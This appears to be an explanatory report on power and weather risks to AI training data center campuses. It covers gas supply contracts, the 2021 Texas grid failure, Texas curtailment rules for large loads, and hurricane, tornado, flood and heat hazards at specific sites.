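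One of the largest permits is for Stargate Frontier, the campus that Vantage Data Centers is building for OpenAI in Shackelford County. It allows 620 gas engines with a total capacity of 2,582 MW, or about 4 MW each. Such a plant is well protected against mechanical breakdowns, because losing 30 engines at once would cut its capacity by only 5%, but a loss of fuel would stop all 620. Amazon similarly plans to run a data center in Pecos County on a large gas plant (Webb, 2026, *Amazon to run West Texas data center on massive gas plant*).

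### Firm and interruptible gas

A gas-fired power plant has to buy both the gas and the right to move it through a pipeline. Either purchase can be firm or interruptible, as EIA's *Natural gas power plants purchase fuel using different types of contracts* (2018) explains. Under a firm contract, the supplier or pipeline company has to deliver the agreed amount except in unforeseeable circumstances. Under an interruptible contract, it can stop delivering for reasons listed in the contract, such as firm customers needing the capacity.

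A firm customer of an interstate pipeline pays one fee to reserve capacity, whether or not it uses it, and another for the gas it ships. An interruptible customer pays only the second fee, according to FERC. Interruptible service is therefore cheaper and works just as well on most days, but it tends to fail in severe cold, when homes need more gas for heating. NYISO's *Winter Storm Fern, Cold Front Test New York's Grid* (2026) warns that power plants without firm gas can run short when electricity demand is highest.

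FERC requires interstate pipelines to deliver gas as each customer's contract specifies, and they may not favor customers based on how they plan to use it, even in extreme weather, according to INGAA (2024), the pipeline companies' trade association. A power plant or training campus therefore couldn't expect special treatment.

Plants that used only firm contracts received 71% of the gas that US power plants bought in 2016, and plants that used only interruptible contracts received 16%. Firm service should be better value for a training campus than for most plants, because the campus runs day and night and would use nearly all the capacity it reserved. But a firm contract only gives the campus priority over customers with interruptible contracts. If the wells or the pipeline fail, the supplier can declare force majeure, a legal notice that events beyond its control prevent it from delivering.

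### When a pipeline or compressor station stops

Gas loses pressure as it flows through a pipeline, so compressor stations, typically 50 to 100 miles apart, raise the pressure again. If one stops, gas keeps arriving for a while because the pipe holds a good deal of it, known as line pack. The pressure then falls, and gas turbines, which need high and steady pressure, have to reduce their output and eventually shut down.

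The pipe holds little gas compared with what a training campus uses. A plant producing 1,000 MW at 40% efficiency burns about 200 million cubic feet of gas a day. A 20-mile pipe two feet in diameter, at 60 times atmospheric pressure, holds enough for about two and a half hours, and the plant can use only some of that before the pressure drops too low.

Operators of a large pipeline network may have spare compressors or other routes for the gas, but a campus at the end of a single branch line has no other route if that line fails.

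Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus with Oracle as its tenant that could cost as much as $165 billion, would depend on a single 17.77-mile gas pipeline. The campus design calls for 2,450 MW from fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026), state regulators twice refused the pipeline, and its planned start slipped from August 2026 to February 2027.

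Oracle is considering trucking in compressed gas, as it has done at a site near Salt Lake City for more than a year, at about four times the price of pipeline gas. This could work for the first part of the campus, but at full power Jupiter would need nearly 800 deliveries a day, or about one every two minutes, assuming fuel cells that are 50% efficient and trailers that hold half a million cubic feet. A long pipeline failure after opening would leave Oracle with the same choice as the construction delay.

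### Why gas is harder to store than diesel

Diesel is a liquid at ordinary temperature and pressure, so a data center can keep it in plain tanks for months. Under the same conditions, gas takes up about a thousand times as much space for the same energy. The owner can compress it, which requires heavy pressure vessels, or cool it to −162°C (−260°F) to make it a liquid, which requires insulated tanks and equipment to turn it back into gas. The table shows roughly how much of each fuel a 1,000 MW campus would need for one day, again for a plant that is 40% efficient.

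| Stored energy | Amount for one day at 1,000 MW |
|---|---|
| Gas at atmospheric pressure | 200 million cubic feet |
| Compressed gas | 400 large truck trailers |
| Liquefied gas | 2.5 million gallons (9.4 million liters) |
| Diesel | 1.5 million gallons (5.7 million liters) |
| Batteries | 24,000 megawatt-hours |

Even diesel is hard to supply in these quantities. Once its tanks were empty, the campus would need more than 160 tanker trucks a day, each carrying about 9,000 gallons, and an ice storm that interrupts the gas supply may also close the roads.

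A dual-fuel turbine can burn gas or diesel, so it can power the campus through a gas interruption until the diesel runs out. Most gas engines ignite their fuel with spark plugs, so they can't burn diesel, which ignites by compression. A developer planning a plant with hundreds of gas engines would have to choose dual-fuel models from the start or buy a second set of generators to run during gas interruptions.

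A second pipeline protects against a break or a compressor failure on the first. It helps much less if both pipelines carry gas from the same fields and those fields freeze.

Grid batteries can commonly cover a gap of two to four hours at full power, long enough to switch to diesel, restart a compressor, or save a checkpoint and shut down cleanly. Replacing the gas supply through a three-day storm would take a battery roughly 20 times as large as a four-hour one.

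Google will combine more than 1,000 MW of wind, solar, gas and storage at the Meitner Energy Center in the Texas Panhandle, according to Patel (2026), in *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center and Generation Complex in Texas Panhandle*. A broken gas pipeline wouldn't stop the wind turbines, but a winter storm could affect all the sources at once, since ice can stop turbines and snow can cover solar panels.

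### Texas in February 2021

Texas ran short of gas and electricity at the same time in February 2021, and each shortage made the other worse. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) describes how this happened. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the grid for most of the state. That grid is nearly separate from the rest of the country's and could import only slightly more than 1,000 MW.

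The first failures occurred in the gas fields around February 7, a week before the blackouts. Gas comes out of the ground with water, which can freeze and block the well or the pipes around it. Producers shut some wells in advance to protect them. Icy roads kept crews from reaching others to make repairs or haul away the water. US gas output fell 28% between February 8 and 17, from 90.8 to 65.4 billion cubic feet a day. Texas output fell to 70.1% below its January average.

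Power plants froze as well. In warm states, many plants have no walls around their boilers and turbines. Apart from ice on wind turbine blades, the most common freezing problem was in the plants' instruments. Many of these measure pressure through a thin tube of water called a sensing line. If the water freezes, the instrument gives a false reading, and the controls may shut down an otherwise working unit. One coal unit stopped while producing 577 MW because frozen sensing lines falsely indicated too much water in its boiler.

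Across Texas and the neighboring regions, freezing caused 44.2% of generator outages, output reductions and failures to start. Fuel problems, mostly with gas, caused another 31.4%.

ERCOT's grid came closest to collapse early on February 15, when generators were failing faster than operators could shed load (disconnect customers). A grid's frequency falls when demand exceeds generation, and operators then have to find more generation or shed load.

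| Time on February 15 | Total load shedding ordered | Grid frequency (normally 60 hertz) |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 a.m. | None, but ERCOT declares an emergency | 59.958 |
| 1:20 a.m. | 1,000 MW | 59.944 |
| 1:45 a.m. | 2,000 MW | 59.820 |
| 1:50 a.m. | 5,000 MW | About 59.5 |
| 1:54 a.m. | 5,000 MW | 59.304, the lowest point |
| 1:55 a.m. | 8,500 MW | 59.306, then rising |
| 2:02 a.m. | 10,500 MW | Above 60 |

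Low frequency can damage generators, so many have relays that disconnect them if it lasts too long. In Texas, a nine-minute timer started when the frequency fell below 59.4 hertz. The frequency stayed below that level for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. Another 4 minutes and 37 seconds would have disconnected about 17,000 MW of generation and might have blacked out the whole ERCOT grid. Restarting a grid after a total blackout is slow, because most power plants need electricity from outside to start.

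The emergency continued long after the frequency recovered. For more than two days, ERCOT was without an average of 34,000 MW of generation, equal to nearly half of its record winter demand. Load shedding reached 20,000 MW on the evening of February 15 and lasted for nearly three days. Utilities normally rotate such cuts so that nobody is without power for long. They had trouble doing so this time because they had to disconnect so much load while sparing hospitals and other critical customers and keeping some circuits in reserve for automatic shedding.

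The power cuts also hit gas wells and processing plants, which need electricity to run. ERCOT decided how much load to shed, but local utilities chose which circuits to disconnect, and nobody had told them that most of these gas facilities were critical. Less gas then reached the power plants, which reduced the electricity supply further.

This loop was a secondary cause of the disaster, though popular accounts sometimes make it the main one. Weather and freezing caused 58% of the fall in gas production, while power loss of any kind caused 23.5%, and part of that came from storm damage to power lines. Of the gas-fired units that had fuel problems, 60% already had them before ERCOT disconnected any customers.

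More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most of them from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put the cost to the state's economy at $80 billion to $130 billion.

### Would an on-site plant have kept a campus running?

Developers often present on-site power as a way to be independent of the grid. In a storm like the one in 2021, that independence would require the plant to run in the cold and its gas supply to continue while the grid was failing.

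Keeping the plant running mainly takes money and care. A campus owner can put engines indoors, insulate and heat the sensing lines, and test everything each autumn. FERC and NERC estimate that protecting instruments and wind turbine blades from ice could have cut the affected capacity in Texas by 67%. But the temperature ratings on equipment are unreliable. In Texas and elsewhere, 81% of the freezing outages occurred above the unit's rated minimum temperature, often because the rating left out the effects of wind or freezing rain.

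The gas supply is harder to secure because most of it is outside the owner's control. A power plant on the campus may burn gas from the same wells as a plant on the grid. If those wells freeze, or lose the grid power they run on, both plants run short of gas. A campus with no electrical connection to the grid therefore still relies on the grid to keep its gas flowing.

A firm contract would probably have helped. Many pipeline operators reported that they met all their firm commitments in 2021, and only 29% of the gas-fired units with unplanned fuel outages had firm contracts for both gas and transport. This figure is weak evidence by itself because it doesn't show how many of the units that kept running had such contracts. More than a hundred units also had unplanned fuel outages despite having firm contracts for both.

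The large number of on-site plants could worsen a gas shortage by adding new demand. If data centers in Texas built all 26,000 MW of their permitted gas generation and ran it at full power and 40% efficiency, they would burn about 5 billion cubic feet of gas a day. They would probably use less, since some of the capacity will be spare. But a campus with a firm gas contract could still take gas that a grid power plant with an interruptible contract needs.

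On-site gas generation would still have protected a campus from load shedding for as long as fuel arrived, and it works well against local problems such as a substation fire. To cope with a regional freeze, a campus also needs several days of stored fuel or the willingness to shut down.

### Results in later winters

Texas responded with Senate Bill 3, which took effect in June 2021. It required state agencies to map the electricity supply chain, including the gas facilities that serve power plants, and required those gas facilities to prepare for extreme weather and accept inspections. Only facilities prepared to run in a weather emergency can now qualify as critical customers that utilities should spare from load shedding. In October 2021, the state's Public Utility Commission ordered generators in ERCOT to take steps such as insulating equipment, installing windbreaks and testing their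 freeze protection every month in winter. Nationally, NERC first required generator owners to have cold-weather plans in April 2023.

These rules cover plants that serve the grid. A campus plant with no connection to ERCOT would probably fall outside most of them, so its owner may have to set its own standard.

The problem extends beyond Texas. In December 2022, Winter Storm Elliott put 90,500 MW of generation out of service across the eastern United States, and grid operators shed 5,400 MW of load, according to POWER Magazine. A series of arctic storms in January 2025 took out 71,022 MW, but operators didn't have to shed any load.

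Winter Storm Fern, in January 2026, caused generator outages about as large as those of January 2025. FERC reported strong performance and no significant disruptions to gas or electricity, and gave much of the credit to better preparation. Goggin (2026) testified to the US House of Representatives that gas production fell by 10 billion cubic feet a day during Fern, compared with about 20 billion during Elliott. ERCOT also had advantages it had lacked in 2021, including batteries, extra fuel stored at some power plants, and federal emergency orders obtained in advance (ERCOT, *Winter Storm Fern*, 2026).

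Power supply was still tight in places. NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, said that several problems had brought the system "close to the edge". For several days, all gas-fired generation in New England depended on scheduled deliveries of liquefied gas into the pipelines. At the height of the storm, gas plants in the PJM region produced 82% of the power planners had counted on, according to the consulting firm Grid Strategies.

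This is good evidence that winter preparation works, but weaker evidence about how the grid would perform in a repeat of the 2021 storm, because each storm strains a region differently. A campus owner can reasonably expect fewer blackouts than five years ago but should still plan for one that lasts several days.

Large customers in Texas also used less power during Fern. ERCOT (2026) estimated that cryptocurrency miners cut their demand by about 4,100 MW, while data centers cut theirs by only 170 MW. Electricity is miners' main running cost, so a price spike can make mining unprofitable. AI companies have far more money tied up in their chips, so they may keep running them even when electricity is very expensive. Voluntary cuts at AI campuses may therefore not free up much power.

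### Senate Bill 6 and compulsory cuts

In 2025, Texas passed Senate Bill 6, which requires data centers and other large, non-critical customers on ERCOT's transmission grid to accept forced cuts in their power use when ERCOT sheds load, Utility Dive reported. The law applies to loads of 75 MW or more that connect from 2026 onward. It also sets up a voluntary program in which large customers can reduce demand or switch to backup generation when utilities ask.

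Stricter conditions apply to a new data center that shares a grid connection with an existing power plant. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* describes the first case to test them, which the Public Utility Commission decided in July 2026. The campus is in the Texas Panhandle, where the developer Crusoe is working with Google. Two data centers of about 265 MW and 260 MW share a connection with a wind farm of 265.5 MW. (The wider site will also have 933 MW of gas turbines that don't connect to the grid.)

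The commission had already required the first data center to shut down fully within 30 minutes in an emergency, without compensation. It then imposed the same condition on the second, which brought the total load that must shut down to 525.5 MW, about twice the output of the wind farm. The companies called this double-counting and argued that the law was meant only to give the grid back the power it lost when the wind farm began serving a data center. The commission answered that if only one data center shut down, the other could use the wind power, and none would reach the grid.

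That reasoning is sound when the wind farm is producing no more than one data center can use. The companies' argument about the size of the obligation was stronger, because shutting down both data centers can free more power than the wind farm produces. ERCOT worried that if it accepted a smaller cut, developers could pair a huge data center with a very small generator and then refuse to disconnect most of the load.

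In 2021, a data center with 30 minutes to disconnect would have been off in time only if ERCOT had ordered it off early. ERCOT declared an emergency 65 minutes before it first shed load, and an order then would have been early enough. If the order had come when load shedding began at 1:20 a.m., the data center could have kept drawing power until 1:50, within minutes of the grid's lowest point.

Compulsory cuts also give the grid no more spare power than it would have had without the campus. Disconnecting a new 1,000 MW campus only removes the demand that the campus added. The rule keeps new campuses from making a shortage worse, which matters a great deal when ERCOT has requests for more than 233,000 MW of new large loads, but it wouldn't have prevented the 2021 blackouts.

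The rules for connecting to the grid are still changing. In March 2026 the commission published a draft standard for new loads of 75 MW or more, with larger financial commitments and disclosure requirements (Greenberg Traurig, *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*). On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centers waiting to connect and paused new connections until it was done. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports an estimate that the pause could cost projects up to $15 billion. ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). The audit doesn't itself change what Senate Bill 6 requires.

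### Why a training run can wait

Hospital patients can't wait for power to return. In 2021, the city of Denton had to cut power to nursing homes after it lost its gas supply. An AI training job can resume from a checkpoint after days without power, so the company mainly loses time.

If a grid operator has to shed 1,000 MW, disconnecting one training campus does far less harm than disconnecting a city. That power would supply 250,000 homes in freezing weather, at 4 kilowatts per home.

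Crusoe objected to the 30-minute rule, arguing that shutting down that fast could cause hardware failures across its servers and lose data. The commission gave priority to the grid and treated the risk as a commercial one that developers had accepted in return for a faster connection.

The argument about data is weak for training, because half an hour should be ample time to save a checkpoint, and the commission told ERCOT to give 60 minutes' notice when practicable. The argument about hardware is more plausible, since chips and their connections expand and contract as they heat and cool, and some equipment that was working before a shutdown may not restart. That risk should be manageable if emergencies are rare, but would matter more if ERCOT used this authority often.

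A campus that shuts down all its servers in freezing weather still needs enough backup power for pumps and heaters to keep the water in its outdoor pipes from freezing.

The companies also objected that the conditions bar these data centers from ERCOT's paid programs for reducing demand, but the commission kept the ban. Payments would give the data centers a reason to cut their power use before an emergency, when it would help most. But they would also mean paying new customers to give back power that was available to the grid before they arrived.

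Campuses that run inference have a better case for an exception, because their users lose service as soon as the computers stop. An operator could cut training first and move some inference to another region if it has spare capacity there. But the commission's order requires the whole data center to disconnect, whatever its computers are doing.

A developer can avoid the rule, and ERCOT's orders, by staying off the grid. White & Case suggests that the 30-minute shutdowns could encourage long-duration storage and fully isolated power systems. If those systems run on gas, the developer takes on the risk that its own supply will freeze.

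## Hurricanes, tornadoes, floods and heat waves

A regional hazard hits a site together with its power lines, roads, staff and repair crews. The 2021 Texas freeze was regional because the same cold stopped gas wells and power plants and iced the roads that crews needed. The fire at London's North Hyde substation was local, since the rest of the city's grid kept working and engineers could drive there. Hurricanes and heat waves are almost always regional. A single tornado usually isn't, but an outbreak of several dozen can be.

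A regional hazard can easily lead to a common-cause failure, because it can affect the backups as well as the main systems. First Street, which sells climate-risk data, notes in *Climate risk in global data center markets* (2026) that operators plan for isolated failures, but a regional event can restrict fuel, water and outside power at once.

### What a 1% yearly chance means

A return period is the average time between events of a given severity. A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, so a place can have two in consecutive years or go two centuries without one.

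A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, but the chance of at least one while the campus is in use is more useful to its owner. The Star's *The hidden threat to the AI boom no one is talking about* (2026) gives the usual working life of a data center as 20 to 30 years. If the years are independent, the chance of avoiding a 100-year flood for 20 years is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, so the chance of at least one is 18%.

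| Return period | Chance in one year | Chance over 20 years | Chance over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 2% | 33% | 45% |
| 100 years | 1% | 18% | 26% |
| 500 years | 0.2% | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| 700 years | 0.14% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

Each figure covers one hazard at one place. A campus that faces five unrelated hazards, each with a 1% chance of occurring each year, has a 63% chance of experiencing at least one of them in 20 years.

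A return period also doesn't indicate severity unless it is paired with a measurement such as wind speed. The *Louisiana State Hazard Mitigation Plan Update 2024* (2024), from the state's emergency office, GOHSEP, puts the 700-year wind speed at 105 to 170 mph, depending on the part of Louisiana. Hurricanes weaken over land, so the lower speeds presumably apply in the north.

Estimates of rare events depend on past records, which may be short. Forty years of measurements are too few to show how often a 100-year flood occurs, so hydrologists fit a curve to the smaller floods and extend it. Patrick McBride, who runs international construction insurance at Zurich, says many data centers are moving to rural areas where land is cheap but records of extreme weather are often very limited (Sina Finance, *AI热潮遭遇"热浪"威胁*, 2026).

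Even a long flood record is misleading if conditions have changed. Roofs and pavement shed rain that a field would have absorbed, so a large development can make floods more frequent on its own site and on neighboring land. Climate change can make them more frequent across a whole region. If the yearly chance of a given flood rose steadily from 1% to 2% over 20 years, the chance of at least one such flood in those years would be 26%, compared with 18% if the yearly chance had stayed at 1%.

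### How Laura and Ida damaged the grid

Louisiana has detailed records of hurricane damage to high-voltage lines because two storms of similar strength hit different parts of the state a year apart. Hurricane Laura came ashore in the southwest on August 27, 2020, with sustained winds of 150 mph. It was the strongest hurricane to hit that area since records began in 1851, according to the National Weather Service's *Hurricane Laura*. Hurricane Ida reached the southeast coast on August 29, 2021, also with 150 mph winds.

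Hurricane Laura knocked out all nine transmission lines into southwest Louisiana. The utility Entergy owns seven of them. Its *Hurricane Laura Restoration Update* (2020), written 12 days after landfall, counted 1,285 transmission structures (the towers and large poles that hold up the wires) destroyed and 492 damaged. Entergy expected its first line into Lake Charles to be working in mid-September, more than two weeks after the storm.

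Redundant lines helped more in Texas. S&P Global (2020) reported that Hurricane Laura disabled eight of the nine lines serving Entergy's customers in the east of the state. By September 8, Entergy had restored power to all of those customers, although four of the nine lines were still out.

Repairs to transmission lines after Hurricane Laura were slow. One structure for a 500,000-volt line weighs about 40,000 pounds and takes three large trucks to move. Daily Energy Insider's *Damaged transmission towers slow Hurricane Laura recovery* describes crews using fan boats, barges and tracked vehicles to reach the worst damage. The day after landfall, the U.S. Department of Energy (2020) reported that a shortage of lodging for crews was limiting repairs in some rural areas.

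Entergy's *Ida Knocks Out Transmission Sources into New Orleans* reports that Hurricane Ida cut all eight major transmission lines into the city. This upset the balance between supply and demand, and the local power plants then shut down too, so the city lost power despite having generation nearby.

But Entergy's *Hurricane Ida Restoration Remains Vigorously Underway* says the storm damaged or destroyed only 12 of the roughly 1,500 structures on seven of the eight lines. Entergy restored the first power to part of the city within 48 hours and had six of the eight lines working within five days. The eighth took longer because Ida had knocked down one of its largest towers.

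| | Laura, 2020 | Ida, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Major transmission lines lost | All nine into southwest Louisiana | All eight into New Orleans |
| Transmission structures damaged or destroyed | More than 1,900 in the final count | About 520, including some damaged spans of wire |
| Distribution poles damaged or destroyed | About 13,700 | More than 30,000 |
| First major line back in service | Expected after more than two weeks | Within two days |

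Hurricane Laura is more relevant to a training campus than Hurricane Ida, although Ida cut power to more people. A campus takes its power directly from the transmission grid, so it doesn't need the street poles and wires that homes do. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Hurricane Ida caused at least 1.2 million electricity customers to lose power* (2021) reports that about 85% of Louisiana customers had power again within 15 days of landfall, by September 13. Many of the rest were waiting for local poles.

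A campus might still have to wait for power after its line came back into service. After Laura, Entergy said its priority was to supply fire and police stations, hospitals, water and communications. If only one or two lines were feeding a region, the utility would have little reason to send a gigawatt to an AI company.

Ida also shows why a long power line is fragile, since the line fails if any one of its towers falls. If a storm gave each tower an independent 0.1% chance of falling, a line with 200 towers would have an 18% chance of failing, and a line with 1,000 towers would have a 63% chance. Real towers don't fail independently, because neighbors face the same gusts and one falling tower may pull down the next. This makes a line more likely to get through the storm with no towers down, but it also makes a line that does fail more likely to need many new towers.

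### Could a hurricane stop Hyperion?

Meta is building its Hyperion training campus at Holly Ridge in Richland Parish, northeast Louisiana. It has committed more than $50 billion to the campus and plans nearly 10 million square feet of buildings and 5 gigawatts of IT power, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. Hyperion would have six times the IT power of Abilene.

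The campus is more than 150 miles from the Gulf, so storm surge can't reach it. Laura's surge stood 17 feet deep in a building near the coast but got no farther north than the Lake Charles area. A hurricane could still stop Hyperion if three things were true:

1. The storm is strong enough, that far inland, to damage the grid around the campus.
2. It disables the lines from every direction, not only those from the coast.
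3. The gas plants near the campus stop too, or can't carry the load alone.

Ten hours after Hurricane Laura made landfall in 2020, it still had sustained winds of 75 mph. Its center was then at about the latitude of the Hyperion campus and roughly 70 miles to the west, based on the position given in the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Laura Tropical Cyclone Update* (2020). Laura fell below hurricane strength around noon as it crossed Interstate 20, which passes close to the campus.

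The strongest gust at Monroe airport, about 25 miles west of Holly Ridge, was 62 mph, according to Bayou State Weather, a private forecasting company. Lake Charles airport recorded 133 mph. Wind force rises with the square of wind speed, so the gust at Lake Charles pushed on buildings about 4.6 times as hard.

A modern data center should easily withstand 62 mph winds. The fans and pipes outside are more exposed than the servers, mainly to flying debris. Power lines are much more vulnerable. Bayou State Weather describes widespread damage to trees and lines across north Louisiana after three to five hours of strong gusts from Hurricane Laura. Most of the damaged lines were probably small local ones, which fall easily when trees hit them. If Laura had tracked 70 miles farther east, its center would have passed over the campus, with gusts perhaps like the 91 mph that the National Weather Service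 recorded in Alexandria, in central Louisiana.

The second condition is harder to meet. In March 2026, Entergy announced a plan for about 240 miles of new 500,000-volt lines, paid for by Meta, to connect south Louisiana with north Louisiana and Arkansas. At a typical five towers per mile, the lines would need around 1,200 towers. But a hurricane weakens as it moves north, so a storm that wrecked the southern end would probably not damage the Arkansas end. Lines that run in opposite directions therefore give much better protection here than two lines to the coast.

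A third route lies to the west, where Entergy Louisiana's *Select transmission projects* lists a 58-mile line under way between Webster and Lincoln parishes. The line will strengthen the grid in north Louisiana, but Hurricane Laura's center passed close to its route, so it is less independent of the other routes than it looks on a map.

Local generation is the biggest uncertainty. Entergy is building two gas plants, totaling about 1,500 MW, in the same parish as the campus, according to Louisiana Economic Development. The March plan would add seven more plants, totaling over 5,200 MW, but they don't have approval yet. The state's Public Service Commission is due to vote on December 16, and several groups have asked a judge to stop the vote, according to *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* (Hawkins, 2026).

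Together, the nine plants have enough capacity for most of Hyperion's planned load. But the plants around New Orleans shut down when the lines failed, and those around Lake Charles couldn't restart until Entergy had energized a line from outside. Even in New Orleans, where Entergy could have run a power station as an island, cut off from the wider grid, it preferred to reconnect first. An island made up mostly of a training campus would be especially hard to run, because few other customers would be there to even out the swings in the chips' power draw.

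A repeat of Hurricane Laura seems more likely to interrupt Hyperion for hours or days than to wreck it. An outage lasting weeks would require a storm that stayed strong much farther inland or destroyed many large towers at once.

A hurricane's rain could also flood a campus. Laura moved quickly, so even its heaviest rainfall was mostly 5 to 11 inches, and that rain fell well to the south. A slower storm could drop far more. If all the floor space is on one level, ten inches of rain on 10 million square feet of roof is about 62 million gallons (236 million liters). That water drains slowly on flat farmland and could flood roads and low-lying electrical equipment even if no river overflowed.

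Official ratings may understate the risk to a campus in the parish. *Richland Parish*, an unofficial page that reproduces figures from the National Risk Index of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, gives the parish a "very low" overall rating. The same page lists about one hurricane every 17 years, one tornado every two years, and an ice storm every year. The rating is low partly because it counts expected losses in dollars, and a rural parish has little valuable property to damage. A $50 billion campus raises the expected losses even if the weather stays the same.

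### Tornadoes

Tornadoes are common in Texas and in the mid-South, the region around Tennessee, Arkansas, Mississippi and northern Louisiana. They come mostly in spring in Texas, but in the mid-South they also occur in winter and often at night, when fewer people see the warning.

*AI Meets Natural Hazard Risk* (2025) puts 796 US data centers (29.8%) in tornado hot spots and 34% in hurricane hot spots. It defines a hot spot as a cluster of neighboring census tracts that all have high risk. The study counts a small server building the same as a gigawatt campus, and a rural tract can be much larger than any campus, so the results are a fair guide to regions but not to particular sites.

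A tornado destroys a narrow strip, so the chance of a hit depends a good deal on the size of the target. Richland Parish covers about 560 square miles and averages 0.48 tornadoes a year, according to figures on the *Richland Parish* page. If each follows a straight track five miles long and 200 yards wide, in a random direction, a tornado would cross some part of a campus two miles on each side in about 1.5% of years. For a single building 1,000 feet across, the chance would be about 0.16% a year, or about once in 600 years.

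A very large campus is much more likely than an ordinary data center to have a tornado cross its land, but that tornado is much less likely to destroy the whole site. It could still stop every building without hitting any of them if it damaged shared equipment, such as the campus's only substation.

Tornadoes are even more likely to hit power lines. On the same assumptions, one would cross a 58-mile line about once every six years. Most tornadoes are too weak to bring down a steel tower, so the line would fail much less often. But the calculation suggests that tornadoes threaten a campus mainly through its connection to the grid, and that lines from several directions protect it well against any one tornado.

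Storms that produce tornadoes often bring hail too. Hail can do little damage to a concrete roof, but large hailstones can flatten the thin metal fins on outdoor coolers, which blocks airflow.

Memphis, home of Colossus 2, also lies near the New Madrid seismic zone, where several earthquakes of about magnitude 7 struck in the winter of 1811–1812. Another of that size could damage a campus, its gas pipelines and the region's bridges at the same time.

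### Floods

A site's flood risk depends more on the height of the ground than on the distance from a river. Transformers, switchgear and backup generators often stand at ground level outside the buildings, so two feet of water can stop a campus even if its server halls stay dry. A flood map that shows the average risk for a county won't show how risk differs between parts of a campus. *How high-resolution data translates flood risk into financial risk* (Singh, MacFarland and colleagues, 2026) presents river flood projections for squares of land 30 meters on a side, fine enough to distinguish a generator yard from the building it serves.

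First Street reports that floods in Texas in 2025 damaged substations and transmission equipment outside data centers, so some sites relied more heavily on diesel. Blocked roads also delayed maintenance. This is a good example of a regional hazard but fairly weak evidence about how often data centers fail, because First Street doesn't name a site that went down or say how long any outage lasted.

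### Four effects of a heat wave

A heat wave stops a campus by raising its need for power and cooling while reducing the supply of both. It rarely breaks buildings or towers.

Cooling equipment loses capacity in a heat wave because heat flows from the coolant to the outside air roughly in proportion to how much warmer the coolant is. If coolant leaves the chips at 45°C, the difference is 20 degrees on a 25°C day but only 5 degrees on a 40°C day, so the same radiators and fans can remove about a quarter as much heat. The operator can run the fans faster or switch on chillers, which use compressors to push heat into hotter air, but both take more electricity. Rows of coolers may also blow hot exhaust into one another, so the air they draw in can be several degrees warmer than the forecast.

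Hot weather also reduces the output of power equipment. A gas turbine takes in a nearly constant volume of air, and hot air is less dense, so the turbine produces less power. Manufacturers rate turbines at 15°C, and a typical one produces roughly 15% less at 40°C. Gas engines of the kind planned for Stargate Frontier usually lose less. Transformers have more trouble shedding their waste heat in hot weather, so they can't carry as much power without damaging their insulation.

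Demand on the grid peaks during a heat wave because people across the region run air conditioning. Neighboring areas have little power to spare when they are hot too.

Long heat waves often come with drought, so water may also run short. The World Economic Forum's *The $3.3 trillion climate question* (2025) notes that drought forces data centers that rely on water for cooling to find alternatives, often at greater cost. Some power plants also need river water for cooling.

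The first two effects can combine to force a campus to cut computing. Suppose an off-grid campus has 1,000 MW of computing equipment and turbines rated at 1,200 MW. On a mild day, cooling takes another 100 MW, which leaves 100 MW to spare. At 40°C, cooling adds 20% to the computing load, so the campus needs 1,200 MW, but the turbines can produce only 1,020 MW. The operator has to cut computing to 850 MW.

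A heat wave that cut computing by 15% for a few hours in the afternoon would be only a nuisance for a training run. Forecasters can usually predict a heat wave several days ahead, so an operator has time to slow the chips or switch off some racks in a controlled way. A sudden cooling failure is more dangerous because densely packed racks heat up very quickly.

### Heat failures since 2022

The best-known heat failures happened in London in July 2022, when the temperature passed 40°C for the first time in the UK. Cooling systems failed at data centers used by Google and Oracle, and both companies' cloud services had hours-long outages. Some websites went offline, according to Carrier Management (2026). First Street attributes the failures to temperatures beyond what the cooling systems could handle, not to physical damage.

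The heat exceeded the previous UK record by more than 1.5°C, so a data center designed for that record plus a small margin would still have fallen short. This is the clearest case of past frequencies being a poor guide for a data center owner.

London is also the second least risky of the 97 data center markets in First Street's ranking. The ranking measures exposure, and London's exposure to heat is low, but its data centers were vulnerable because their designers had expected mild summers. A campus in Texas regularly faces 40°C, so its designers are much less likely to underestimate the heat.

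During record heat in June 2026, the chillers failed at a data center on the grounds of Queen Alexandra Hospital in Portsmouth, England. The hospital declared a critical incident and had to move some planned appointments and procedures, according to ServerNews' *Британская больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте* (2026). The data center is tiny compared with a training campus, but it lost its cooling in the same way as the London sites had four summers earlier.

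The American reports from that summer describe strain on the grid. ABC News' *Heat adds to strains on areas with data centers* (2026) covered the eastern states in early July. A month later, Storrow (2026), in *Extreme heat offers sneak peak of grid’s data center challenges*, described a surge in power use that was straining regional grids. These reports show that the third effect, peak demand, is already familiar to grid operators before most of the planned campuses have opened. Strain is not an outage, though, and it doesn't show that heat has shut down a large training campus.

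### Air, evaporative and closed-loop cooling

How well a campus withstands a heat wave depends largely on how it releases its waste heat outdoors. Even a campus with liquid-cooled chips can use either evaporation or dry radiators to do this.

| Cooling method | How it works | Main limit in a heat wave | Water use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside air | Fans blow filtered outdoor air past the servers | Air temperature | Little or none |
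| Evaporative | Some of the water evaporates and cools the rest | Humidity and water supply | High |
| Closed-loop liquid with dry coolers or chillers | Sealed pipes carry heat from the chips to outdoor fans | Air temperature and the power for fans and chillers | Very low after the first fill |

Cooling with outside air is cheap and simple, but without other equipment it can't supply servers with air cooler than the air outdoors. It also can't remove enough heat from the densest AI racks.

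Evaporation can cool water below the air temperature, and it works best in dry air. On a hot afternoon in West Texas, at 38°C and 20% humidity, it can in theory cool water to about 21°C. At 35°C and 60% humidity, which is more like Louisiana, the limit is about 28°C, even though the air is cooler.

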